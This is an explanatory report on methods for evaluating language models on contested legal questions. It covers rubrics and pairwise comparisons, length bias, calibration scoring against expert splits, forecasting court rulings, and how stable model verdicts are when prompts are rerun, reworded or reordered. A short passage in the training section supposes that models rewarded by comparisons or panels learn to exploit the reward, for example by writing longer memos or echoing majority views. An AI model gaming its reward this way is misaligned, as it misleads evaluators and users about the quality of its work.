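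### Why the rubrics missed the difference

Yang and colleagues also compared the scores of responses from different levels on the same criterion. The two responses tied in about three quarters of these comparisons. An excellent response outscored an intermediate one only slightly more often than the reverse, in 14.1 per cent of all comparisons against 10.5 per cent.

The content of the rubrics probably explains some of this. In a sample of five rubrics with 84 criteria, 80 per cent concerned one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. A criterion that asks whether a memo mentions a deadline can't distinguish a memo that only mentions it from one that explains what happens if the client misses it. Other rubrics might do better, as Yang and colleagues accept, so the result applies more to these rubrics than to rubrics in general.

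The scooter rubric could have the same weakness. If every strong model states both precedents and lists the arguments for each side, they will all score 18 or 19. Before using the rubric to rank models, the evaluator should test it on answers that lawyers already consider clearly better or worse and see which criteria separate them. A criterion that every answer meets doesn't help rank them, but it may still be worth keeping to catch a future model that fails it.

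### How much of the preference was length

The comparisons have a serious problem too, because the higher-level response was the longer one in 99.3 per cent of pairs. Excellent responses were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. A grader who always chose the longer response would have beaten every lawyer in the study.

Yang and colleagues therefore asked twelve of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons with the lengths reversed. The excellent response stayed the same, and Claude wrote a new lower-level response that was longer than the excellent one by as much as the old one had been shorter. If the excellent response had 1,000 words and the intermediate one 500, the new intermediate response had about 1,500. The lawyers preferred the excellent response 43.7 per cent of the time after the change, down from 70.3 per cent originally.

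A simple model divides the original preference into a part *L* that goes with length and a part *Q* that goes with everything else. If reversing the lengths reverses *L* and leaves *Q* alone, then

0.5 + *Q* + *L* = 0.703 and 0.5 + *Q* − *L* = 0.437.

This makes *L* 13.3 percentage points and *Q* 7.0 points, so about 66 per cent of the advantage over chance was associated with length. This estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 44 to 94 per cent.

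Laziness may not explain the lawyers' choices. A longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, and Claude may have added useful analysis to reach 1,500 words, which would make the new "intermediate" responses better than their label. In the original comparisons, a bigger gap in length also didn't make lawyers more likely to choose the longer response.

Still, the finding considerably weakens the case for comparisons. The model implies that, at equal length, lawyers would choose the excellent response about 57 per cent of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54.2 per cent. Those two figures aren't directly comparable either, because length may have raised the rubric scores too, and the follow-up collected only comparisons. So the study doesn't establish which method better detects quality when answers are equally long.

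The prompts also limit the findings. They raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real brief may be deep but imprecise, or thorough but hard to follow. They may also have left traces of style that a lawyer could notice without following the argument. When Yang and colleagues generated responses with mixed profiles, comparisons kept a similar lead over rubrics, but GPT-5.4 graded those responses instead of lawyers. None of this directly tests grading on contested questions, because the lawyers judged the quality of work rather than choosing between two defensible verdicts.

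### Law professors judging one another's answers

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) used comparisons without any constructed levels in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, a study of contracts teaching. They recruited 16 American professors who teach from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor then answered ten questions written by others, spending about three minutes on each and doing no research if possible. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same questions, as did Google's NotebookLM, which had access to the casebook.

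The professors then made 2,918 comparisons without knowing who had written what. In each one they chose the answer they would rather give a student, and could not declare a tie. The models won 75.33 per cent of their comparisons with professors on average, and all 16 professors preferred the models' answers overall. The professors could also flag an answer as bad enough to harm a student's learning. On average they flagged 3.53 per cent of the models' answers and 12.06 per cent of the professors' answers, though the rate for individual professors ranged from 1 to nearly 40 per cent.

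Unlike a ranking, the flags show whether each answer was acceptable. An evaluator can add a similar question to any comparison with almost no extra work.

The study also shows that the choice of statistic can change a ranking. By win rate, NotebookLM beat or tied with every professor. In the Bradley–Terry ranking, Gemini came first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third, probably because NotebookLM lost about 60 per cent of its direct comparisons with Gemini.

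Newer models have not always done better on these questions. Salinas and colleagues used a language model, Llama-4 Maverick, to judge answers from more systems. Every system beat the professors on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, but Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The professors answered in a hurry, however, and an hour of research might have changed some of their answers.

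The study by Salinas and colleagues is also less informative about contested questions than it first appears. They treat hypotheticals, in which students apply the law to new facts, as questions that often have no single correct answer, but the professors who wrote the study's ten hypotheticals labelled eight of them as having a clear answer. Only ten of all 40 questions were labelled as having an unclear answer because the standard was vague or because authority was missing or in conflict. The models' lead did not differ significantly between the labels.

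### Whether the professors shared a standard

Study co-author Sarath Sanga argues in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that two opposing arguments can both be good, and that the models met the "latent professional standard" by which lawyers judge each other's work. The evidence for such a standard is that the professors agreed with one another more than their shared preference for the models' answers would explain.

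The study's supplement defines the minimum required agreement as |1 − 2*p*|, where *p* is the share of judges who prefer Gemini's answer to a professor's. At Gemini's overall win rate of 75.92 per cent, the minimum is 0.52. Observed agreement averaged about 0.65 for hypotheticals and questions about doctrine, 0.68 for questions about particular cases or statutes, and 0.77 for questions of policy.

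The minimum is very low, which makes the gap look large. Two judges who each favour the human answer in 24 per cent of pairs will agree only 52 per cent of the time if they never favour it in the same pair. That is the most disagreement Fischman's bounds allow at those rates. Judges who chose independently would sometimes favour the same human answer by chance. They would agree *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of the time, or 63 per cent, where *p* is the rate at which each judge favours the human answer.

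Another problem is that Salinas and colleagues calculate the minimum for each pair of answers from the same votes as the observed agreement. Suppose ten professors judge a pair and eight prefer Gemini's answer. Among the 45 pairings of professors, 28 agree on Gemini and one agrees on the human answer, so observed agreement is 29 out of 45, or 64 per cent. The minimum is 60 per cent, and agreement exceeds it by four points only because the two professors in the minority agree with each other. Observed agreement calculated in this way can never fall below the minimum, and it exceeds the minimum whenever at least two judges are in the minority, even if every judge voted by tossing a weighted coin.

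Independent choice is a fairer basis for comparison. The table uses Gemini's win rates, which ranged from 74.24 per cent for hypotheticals to 77.17 per cent for questions about cases and statutes.

| Type of question | Agreement if judges chose independently | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cases and statutes | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Doctrine | 0.62 to 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Hypotheticals | 0.62 | 0.65 |
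| Policy | 0.62 to 0.65 | 0.77 |

For most question types the excess is three points or less, which could easily be chance with only ten questions of each type. For policy questions it is at least twelve points, which is harder to attribute to chance. One policy question, for example, is why contract law disfavours punitive damages. Professors can agree on which explanation is better without agreeing on who should win a case.

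Another result in the supplement is better evidence of a common standard. The judges tended to choose a human answer more often when the other judges had rated its author highly, so they were responding to something they all recognised, which could have been legal skill or something as simple as length.

Pairs of lawyers in JudgmentBench agreed about which level was better 55.3 per cent of the time, no more than the 55.7 per cent expected of independent judges with the same win rate. But the lawyers were mostly reading different versions, so a shared reaction to a particular response could hardly have shown up in these figures.

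### The objection about polish

Even when agreement is real, experts who choose quickly may all be rewarding the fluent, orderly prose that language models write rather than the quality of the legal reasoning.

Salinas and colleagues tried to test this by predicting the professors' choices from seven features of the text, including length, structure, confident tone and ease of reading. Length was the only feature that significantly improved an answer's chances of being chosen. Tone and structure made no detectable difference, and answers that were easier to read did slightly worse. The models won more often than these features together predicted.

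This is good evidence against the idea that the professors were swayed by confidence or readable prose. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the models' lead came from legal content, because the analysis didn't measure content. For instance, smooth transitions between sentences could have helped the models without affecting any of the seven features.

Julian Nyarko, who worked on both studies, gives another reply in *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, a Stanford Law School podcast interview. He thinks the models' answers were often more complete, with edge cases and exceptions to exceptions, while the professors went straight to the point. That is a difference in substance, but also in length, because covering exceptions takes words. It also isn't obvious that a confused first-year student is better off with the exceptions. The prompts did hold the models to lengths taken from the professors'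 sample answers, usually between 50 and 108 words, which at least ruled out the very large length gaps found in JudgmentBench.

Nyarko's own experience also supports the objection. He had Claude Opus draft a company's charter from a list of agreed terms and thought the result looked fine, but a colleague who specialises in venture financing told him it was trash. Nyarko teaches contracts, so the danger extends beyond laypeople. The danger was probably smaller in the professors' study, where everyone judged short answers in a subject they taught, than it would be for lawyers comparing fifty-page agreements outside their field.

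An evaluator can test her own graders for this. She can take two scooter answers, add a legal error to the more fluent one (for example, that the court held the pram to be a vehicle), and check whether lawyers still prefer it. She can also pad the weaker answer with repetition until it is longer than the other. If the lawyers still prefer the answer with the error, or switch to the padded one, a ranking based on their comparisons is a poor measure of legal reasoning.

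### Ranking, diagnosis or both

Side-by-side comparisons are better for ranking models, provided that the answers have similar lengths and the evaluator has dealt with the lawyers' preferences about the verdict. To find out what a model does badly, she needs a rubric, because a ranking can show that one model is weaker than another but not that the weaker one keeps ignoring the pram ruling. She also needs a rubric, or at least some fixed conditions, to decide whether any of the models is good enough for the rider to rely on.

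At JudgmentBench's median times, comparing every pair of answers takes longer than scoring each answer with a rubric once there are more than about six answers. The study used three responses per task, which makes three pairs, so each lawyer made as many judgments with one method as with the other. Ten answers make 45 pairs, which would take about 86 minutes to compare, while rubric scoring would take 47. An evaluator can skip many of the pairs and use the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the missing results, but the estimates will be less precise. Rubrics also take time to write, which the median of 4.73 minutes per rubric score doesn't include.

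For a contested question like the scooter case, using both methods is often worth the money. The evaluator first removes answers that invent or misquote an authority. Lawyers then compare the remaining answers, and a smaller group scores a sample of those answers with the rubric. If the lawyers consistently prefer an answer that the rubric scores lower, someone should read both answers closely. The rubric may have left out something valuable, or the lawyers may have preferred the answer because it was longer. Yang and colleagues suggest having lawyers use a rubric to organise their thoughts before they compare answers, but they haven't tried it.

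### Training models on either signal

Developers use the same two kinds of judgment to train models. When they use comparisons, they train a separate model to predict which answer people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the separate model scores highly. When they use a rubric, the reward is the number of points an answer earns.

Yang and colleagues did not train any models, so JudgmentBench doesn't show whether rubric scores or comparisons would train a better legal model. They cite earlier work in which rubrics worked well as rewards, including in medicine and science. Much of that work assumes that a rubric generated from a reference answer is about as informative as one written by an expert. The evidence for that assumption comes from fields with unusually clean reference answers, and nobody knows whether it holds where the reference answers are in dispute.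 Researchers could train one reward model on JudgmentBench's comparisons and another on its rubric scores, then test both on tasks that neither has seen.

The better method for ranking finished answers may not be the better one for training, because models learn to exploit flaws in the reward. A model rewarded for winning comparisons could learn to write longer memos. A model rewarded with Harvey's rubrics would get the same points on most criteria for an intermediate response as for an excellent one, so the reward would do little to improve it beyond the intermediate level. And if lawyers tend to prefer answers that reach their own result, a model trained on the scooter panel's comparisons could learn to uphold the fine every time.

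## Scoring the conclusion itself

The scooter rubric gives up to two points for a clear conclusion with reasons, whichever side it favours. An evaluator can instead leave the verdict unscored, accept any verdict that enough experts consider defensible, compare the model's stated probability with how the experts split, or score the answer as a forecast of what a court will do.

### Ignoring the verdict or accepting more than one

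Giving no marks for the verdict suits a test of reasoning and gives graders less chance to reward the side they agree with. The drawback is that a careful answer could end with a ten-year prison sentence for the rider, which the law rules out, and lose no marks.

An evaluator can prevent this by accepting only verdicts that the experts consider defensible. She already has the data if she asked each lawyer whether a decision for the other side would be defensible. Under an answer key, a model that took the minority side on ten contested questions scored 90 per cent, the same as a model that got ten clear questions wrong. If the evaluator accepts both defensible verdicts on the contested questions, the first model scores 100 per cent and the second still scores 90.

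She has to decide how many lawyers must accept a verdict for it to pass. In the invented close call, eleven of the twelve accept each result, so any sensible threshold admits both. In the invented firm split, eight accept upholding the fine and six accept quashing it. A two-thirds threshold would fail every answer that quashes the fine, leaving upholding it as the only correct verdict. A threshold of a quarter would admit both results but exclude one that only one eccentric lawyer accepts. She should choose the threshold before she sees any model's answers, and ask a lawyer about any verdict the panel didn't consider, such as a conviction without a fine.

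When a close question has two acceptable conclusions, a model that guesses between them passes every time. Graders can therefore use a set of acceptable conclusions to identify unacceptable ones, but not to rank the models that avoid them.

### Comparing a probability with the panel's split

A model can reach the same verdict as most lawyers and still be far too sure of it. To detect this, the evaluator can ask the model how likely a randomly chosen lawyer, qualified in the town's jurisdiction, would be to uphold the fine. This is a different question from how likely the fine is to be lawful, so a model could consistently answer 58 per cent to one and 90 per cent to the other.

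The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability that the lawyer upholds the fine, and *o* is 1 if she upholds it and 0 if she quashes it. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident mistake scores 1. If a share *q* of the panel would uphold the fine, the expected score is

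*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

In the scooter case, *q* is 7/12.

| Stated probability of upholding | Score if the lawyer upholds | Score if she quashes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.176 | 0.336 | 0.243 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.903 | 0.378 |

The term *q*(1 − *q*) comes from the lawyers' own disagreement, so no model can avoid it. Here it is 0.243, which is the best expected score a model can get, and the evaluator should subtract it before comparing contested questions with settled ones. Squaring the gap also matters, because with the unsquared gap a model would do best by claiming to be 100 per cent sure that the lawyer would side with the majority.

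The overconfident model scores clearly worse, but the scores of the models that say 58 and 50 per cent differ by only 0.007. If every question split seven to five and the evaluator drew one lawyer for each, she would need about 1,000 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Using all twelve lawyers' answers would cut this to about 85 questions, provided the lawyers answer independently, but the panel would still have to write about 1,000 answers. With one lawyer per question, she would need fewer than 100 questions to tell a model that says 95 per cent from one that says 50. The method is therefore much better at detecting gross overconfidence than at distinguishing small differences in judgment. A panel of twelve is also too small to show that 58 per cent is closer than 50 to the view of the whole profession.

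Scoring the same probabilities against a gold label would reverse the ranking. If the label is "fine upheld", the model that gives 95 per cent scores 0.003 and beats the model that describes the panel accurately, which scores 0.176. An evaluator who asks for probabilities but scores them against a gold label will reward overconfidence on the questions where it does the most harm.

### What a model learned from split votes

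Developers can train models on expert disagreement as well as grade them against it. Normally a model learns to give the majority's answer. With soft labels it learns the share of experts on each side, so the label for the scooter case would be 58 per cent instead of "fine upheld". Xu and colleagues tried this with votes from the European Court of Human Rights. They used LegalBERT, a small model trained on legal text and far weaker than current systems.

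LegalBERT's predicted probability of a violation differed from the judges' vote share by an average of 41 percentage points on split decisions and 25 points on unanimous ones. Soft labels reduced both gaps by less than half a point but produced fewer extreme predictions when the judges disagreed.

Xu and colleagues tried a standard correction for overconfidence, dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, which pulled every probability towards 50 per cent whether or not the case had divided the judges. Measured against the court's decisions, the model's confidence became nearly right on average, with the calibration error falling from 24 points to 3. The gap between the model's probabilities and the judges' votes fell from 41 points to 28 on split cases, but rose from 25 to 37 on unanimous cases, which were thirteen times as common in the test set.

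An evaluator should therefore report contested and settled questions separately, because a model that always hedges can look well matched to the experts on the contested ones. Hedging is also wrong for many split votes. When six judges outvote one, the accurate figure is 86 or 14 per cent. Split cases were generally harder for LegalBERT than unanimous ones, but among the 112 split votes in the test set, a case's difficulty for the model had almost no correlation with how evenly the judges had divided.

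Polling several models doesn't reproduce the judges' range of views either. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 32 models how they would have voted in 1,749 US Supreme Court cases. The models clustered more tightly than the justices on a scale of political leaning estimated from the votes. An evaluator who replaced her twelve lawyers with twelve models would probably find too little disagreement.

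### Matching ordinary people

Some legal standards depend partly on what ordinary people think. If the park ban covered only vehicles that "unreasonably disturb" other visitors, the visitors' opinions might matter as much as the lawyers'. In *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tested whether language models reproduce such judgments by taking three experiments that had been run on lay people and repeating them on up to twelve models.

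In the negligence experiment, people read about accidents and rated, on a 21-point scale, how negligent someone was for not taking a precaution. Their ratings rose by an average of 5 points when the precaution was common practice. The cost of the precaution hardly affected their ratings, although economic theories of negligence treat it as central. The models showed the same pattern, but more weakly. When they played invented people with a realistic mix of backgrounds, the ratings of the model closest to the human result rose by 2.6 points. Without those roles, the closest model's ratings rose by 4.6 points.

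A model can identify what matters to people and still misjudge how much it matters. In the scooter case, it might list the scooter's low speed as a point in the rider's favor but underestimate how many lawyers find that persuasive.

Another experiment described a hidden $2.99 charge that the fine print allowed, even though the customer had been assured otherwise. When asked whether a court would enforce the term, most models gave ratings close to the lay average, and a minority were close to people with legal training. When asked whether the customer had consented, about four models were close to the lay group and five to the people with legal training. The same model may therefore agree with the public on one question and with lawyers on the next, which is a problem for an evaluator who wants to estimate lawyers' opinions.

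The third experiment gave the least consistent results. People thought a customer had consented more when a clerk lied about reward points than when the clerk lied about what was in the box, even though they thought the lie about points would matter more to him. Most of the nine models did not reproduce both parts of this pattern. Arbel compared average ratings, not the spread of opinion, and a model can match an average without reproducing how divided people are.

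### Forecasting a court

The rider may care more about the ruling than about lawyers' opinions, and if law is simply a prediction of what courts will do, as Holmes held, only the ruling counts. The evaluator can use the same Brier formula, setting *o* to 1 if the court upholds the fine.

*Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) is the classic comparison of expert and statistical forecasts of US Supreme Court decisions, covering the 2002 term. Before oral argument, 83 legal experts, including 38 former Supreme Court clerks, predicted whether the court would affirm or reverse the lower court in cases within their fields. They could consult anything they liked. The statistical model used six facts about each case, such as which appeals court it came from, what kind of party had brought it and whether the ruling below was liberal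 or conservative.

The statistical model predicted 75.0 per cent of the 68 outcomes correctly, while 59.1 per cent of the experts' predictions were correct. They were about equally accurate on individual justices' votes, at 66.7 per cent for the model and 67.9 per cent for the experts. The model did better on outcomes largely because it was better at predicting Justice O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case.

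Martin and colleagues call the model "essentially nonlegal", and some of its errors show why. Two cases that term challenged affirmative action in university admissions, one at a law school and one for undergraduates. Because both cases had the same six characteristics, the model predicted that O'Connor would vote to reverse in both. She did so only in the undergraduate case. In a technical dispute over moving a lawsuit from state to federal court, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous affirmance, while the model predicted a five-to-four reversal. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004), a fuller account, reports that the experts did comparatively well on cases about judicial power, and the model on cases about economic activity.

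In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) updates the contest with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that he trained on the court's 2010 to 2023 terms. The model used features drawn from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument to predict each justice's vote in the 2024 term. The table compares the model with the older forecasters and with FantasySCOTUS, a website where people predict the court's decisions.

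| Forecaster | Term | Outcomes right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the original contest | 2002 | 59% | 68% |
| Statistical model in the original contest | 2002 | 75% | 67% |
| Simplified version of that model, retrained | 2024 | 72% | 68% |
| FantasySCOTUS players | 2024 | 76% | about 80% |
| Stiglitz's language model | 2024 | 82% | 74% |
| Always predicting "reverse" | 2024 | 73% | 65% |

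The last row makes the others less impressive. The justices mostly choose cases they suspect the lower court got wrong, so they usually reverse. Stiglitz's model got 46 of 56 outcomes right, only five more than answering "reverse" every time would have. It identified 7 of the 15 affirmances, including only one of the six unanimous ones.

The model's probabilities are better evidence of skill. Its Brier score for outcomes was 0.16, better than the 0.20 a forecaster would have scored by giving every case a 73 per cent chance of reversal. The model had less information than the FantasySCOTUS players, who could read commentary and wait until just before the decision to make their predictions. But it led them by only a few cases, which could easily be luck.

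General-purpose models can do about as well without special training. Stiglitz cites a study by Haim and colleagues in which several such models correctly predicted 76 to 82 per cent of outcomes in the 2023 term, slightly below the human crowd. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term. It found that the usual accuracy measures overstated the models' ability, because much of their success with individual votes came from knowing how the justices normally line up. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the court settled on narrow technical grounds. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes the same tendency in a model that read the briefs for the 2024 term. It predicted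 unanimity in 21 per cent of cases, while the court was unanimous in 42 per cent. These models all have successors, which may do better.

An evaluator also needs to decide whether to score the justices' individual votes or which side wins. Feldman (2026) points out that a model can predict most of the votes correctly and still get the result wrong by misjudging the justices who decide it. In a five-to-four case, one wrong vote out of nine is enough to change the predicted winner.

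Accuracy also depends on how predictable the court is. Josh Blackman, who launched FantasySCOTUS in 2009, wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the Supreme Court has become more predictable because fewer votes are in doubt. A model could therefore improve its record from one decade to the next without becoming better at forecasting.

### Why a good brief can lose

When two excellent lawyers argue against each other, one of them loses, perhaps because she had worse facts, a binding precedent against her or a judge who had already made up his mind. The court may also decide on a ground that neither side thought important. Stiglitz notes that the Supreme Court sometimes avoids the main dispute by ruling on whether it or the lower court had jurisdiction.

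The side a lawyer represents can affect whether she wins more than the quality of her work does. Feldman puts the historical win rate for the party that brings a case to the Supreme Court at 66 per cent or more, so a mediocre brief for that party may well have a better chance than a superb one for its opponent. The 2002 statistical model correctly forecast three outcomes in four without using the briefs.

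Even when good writing helps a party win, it takes many cases to detect the effect from results. Suppose a strong brief wins 55 per cent of the time and an ordinary one 50 per cent (invented figures). If half of all briefs are strong, a win raises the chance that a particular brief was strong from 50 to only 52 per cent. An evaluator would need about 1,600 cases of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference from results alone, and she would learn more by reading a few of the briefs.

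Contested questions make outcomes even less informative. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) put questions based on split court decisions to three models. GPT-4o agreed with the court's result 53.9 per cent of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9 per cent and Gemini 1.5 46.4 per cent. The researchers expected even a good model to score only slightly above 50 per cent, because the judges themselves had disagreed. They expected it to beat 50 per cent at all because they thought the winning side's arguments were probably a little stronger and the decisions had since moved the law in that side's favour. On that reasoning, an excellent lawyer would score little better than someone guessing at random, so the score can't do much to identify excellent lawyers.

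### Copying the profession's errors

Comparing models with the experts' split keeps scores from depending on the luck of a single ruling, but it can reward a model for repeating the profession's mistakes. Suppose ten of twelve lawyers would uphold a fine because they all rely on a regulation that the town has repealed. A model that accounts for the repeal and puts the chance of upholding at 10 per cent gets an expected Brier score of 0.68. A model that doesn't, and puts the chance at 83 per cent, gets a better score of 0.14. This will especially trouble anyone who accepts the right-answer thesis.

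Shared prejudice causes the same problem. Arbel describes a "majoritarian bent" in language models, which favour common patterns in their training text and then learn from the preferences of human raters. He also recalls the feminist criticism that the law's "reasonable person" was often really a reasonable man. A model that matched lay or professional opinion perfectly would reproduce that bias too. Because a model's training ends at a certain date, it may also repeat a view that people have since abandoned.

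A model can predict an opinion without sharing it. A good adviser can tell the rider that most local lawyers would expect him to lose, and then explain why they are wrong. Similarly, if the prompt asks what share of lawyers would uphold the fine, the model can answer 83 per cent and still argue for quashing it. The Brier score then measures how accurately the model predicts the profession's opinion, and the rubric measures how well it argues. The evaluator should report the two scores separately, since a combined score would let accurate prediction make up for poor reasoning.

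A grader can also use a model's dissent to check the panel. If the model cites a repeal, for example, she can show it to the lawyers, ask them to vote again, and stop scoring against the first vote if they change sides. Where the standard is what ordinary people find reasonable, there may be less error to correct, because their opinion is part of the legal test. A court might still reject that opinion if it rests on prejudice.

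This works for a missed regulation but not for a mistaken belief that lawyers hold too firmly to reconsider. It also depends on the score being used only for measurement. If developers reward a model for matching the panel whenever it gives legal advice, the model may learn to recommend what most lawyers already believe, even when it could have made a better argument for the other side.

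## Testing whether the model's conclusion is stable

An evaluator can test whether a model's conclusion is stable without the panel of lawyers or court ruling she would need to score it. She can give the model the scooter case again, reword it, swap the order of the two sides' arguments, change the rider's job, or give one side a better advocate, and see whether the verdict changes. Of these changes, only the better advocate is a good reason for a different verdict.

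A model can reach the same conclusion in every run and still be wrong. When Posner and Saran ran their choice-of-law case on GPT-4.1, it always chose the law of the state where both parties lived, so it was right in every run under South Dakota's standard and wrong in every run under Wyoming's rule.

### Asking the same question twenty times

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, compares language models to a judge whom the Supreme Court of Virginia removed after he settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. The researchers took 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which one judge dissented. They left out very long decisions, cases that depended on state law, and very short decisions, which often concern simple procedural points. They used OpenAI's o1 model to condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one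 paragraph of argument for each side. They instructed it to change the names, make the two sides equally strong and give no hint of who had won.

Three models then answered each question 20 times. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each word, to zero. Even so, Claude 3.5 changed sides at least once on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. The likely causes include tiny rounding differences between the servers that handle the requests.

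A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument. In one commercial speech case, for instance, some answers found a restriction broader than necessary and others didn't. A lawyer who saw only one answer would have had no warning that the model also reached the opposite conclusion.

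The three models were mostly unstable on different questions, which is not what we would expect if instability were a sign that a question is close. All three were unstable on 24 questions, when chance would have produced about 11 or 12, and the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. Every question came from a split decision, which may have left too little variety for a strong correlation to appear, but on this evidence an evaluator can't use one model's instability to find contested questions.

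Those models are long out of date. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, by Suttle and Lillis, tests newer ones on 15 questions from split decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Given only the facts and the legal issue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer in 97 per cent of runs, GPT-5.1 in 93 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 92 per cent. Magistral, a small open model, did so in 71 per cent. Newer versions of the larger models have since come out and may be even more consistent.

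"Changed sides at least once" is a poor statistic because it depends on how many times the evaluator runs the model. A model that upholds the fine 95 per cent of the time will look unstable in 64 per cent of tests with 20 runs, but in only 23 per cent of tests with five. The chance that two runs disagree doesn't depend on the number of runs. The evaluator calculates it just as she does for two lawyers, so a split of 14 to 6 gives 44 per cent and a split of 19 to 1 gives 10 per cent. But disagreement between runs doesn't mean the same thing as disagreement between lawyers. Posner and Saran accept the criticism that repeated runs are like asking one person again and again.

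### Rewording the question

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The case was an insurance dispute over a trampoline that a contractor had set into the ground. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such answers depend on the wording of the question. It gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes, with the question about each worded in nine ways. The wordings included "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?", the same question with the options reversed to "no or yes", and questions about whether the model agreed that John was covered, or that he was not.

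The verdict stayed the same across all nine wordings in nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether the model disagrees that John is not covered. But even without the four wordings that most often produced a different verdict from the rest, the verdicts were unanimous only 33 per cent of the time. Anyone who wants a particular result could keep rewording the question until the model gives it.

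Most of these models were small, and the strongest was GPT-4. Purushothama and colleagues chose models that had little further training after learning from large amounts of text, because Newsom's argument rested on how much text chatbots learn from. The results are therefore stronger evidence against that argument than against current products.

The study also shows that consistency can be worthless. Three of the models, which the researchers compare to stopped clocks, gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

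They then compared the models with about 1,300 Americans who had judged the same disputes. GPT-4 came closest. With the best possible cut-off for turning its probabilities into verdicts, it matched the majority in 83 per cent of disputes, while answering "covered" every time would have matched it in 61 per cent. In one dispute, a sculptor had filled her bath with paint, which leaked through the floor. The policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 per cent of people did.

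Purushothama and colleagues also describe a 2026 follow-up in which Petersen and others tested GPT-5. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording but still didn't track people's answers well, so a newer model can evidently become more stable without agreeing much more with people.

### Swapping the order and the advocates

Because a judge hears both sides, Suttle and Lillis tested 20 models or settings in that role. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side of the 15 questions. Each judge model then read the facts and one argument per side, always from two different advocates, and named the winner.

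They measured persuadability by how much the result depended on who was arguing. Since each advocate appeared at random on either side, two advocates should win equally often if the quality of their arguments made no difference. If they win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* trials against each other,

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| ÷ 2*n*.

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the judge's persuadability is 0.25, out of a maximum of 0.5. The judges' average scores across all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more persuasive advocate typically won 58 to 70 per cent of the time. The gap in wins was usually widest when GPT-5.1 argued against GPT-4o.

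The table gives results for seven of the judges. The last column comes from a separate test. In that test, the model first decided without any arguments and then, in a fresh conversation, read an argument only for the side it had rejected.

| Judge model | Better advocate's win rate in the most lopsided pairing | Verdict changes when the order is swapped | Changes sides after reading only the other side's argument |
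|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 22% | 44% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Magistral Small | 72% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano's verdicts were unstable, as the other two columns show, even though it was the hardest judge to persuade on the first measure. Swapping the order changed its verdict 58 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. It resisted good advocates because it could hardly distinguish them from bad ones. Gemini's verdicts changed little on any of the tests, which suggests that it had a view of its own. An evaluator who reported only persuadability would have made the two models look similarly stable.

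A model's average bias towards the side presented first isn't enough to show whether its conclusions are stable. GPT-5 nano favoured that side in 51 per cent of trials, which looks fair.

Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the arguments affects verdicts well beyond run-to-run variation. That seems right for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but doubtful for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that gives its usual answer in 92 per cent of runs will give different answers in 8 to 15 per cent of pairs of identical runs, depending on whether its variation is concentrated in a few questions or spread evenly. Gemini's verdict changed with the order in 11 per cent of cases, which is within that range. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured the 92 per cent without any arguments in the prompt. Running each order several times would settle whether order affects Gemini's verdicts.

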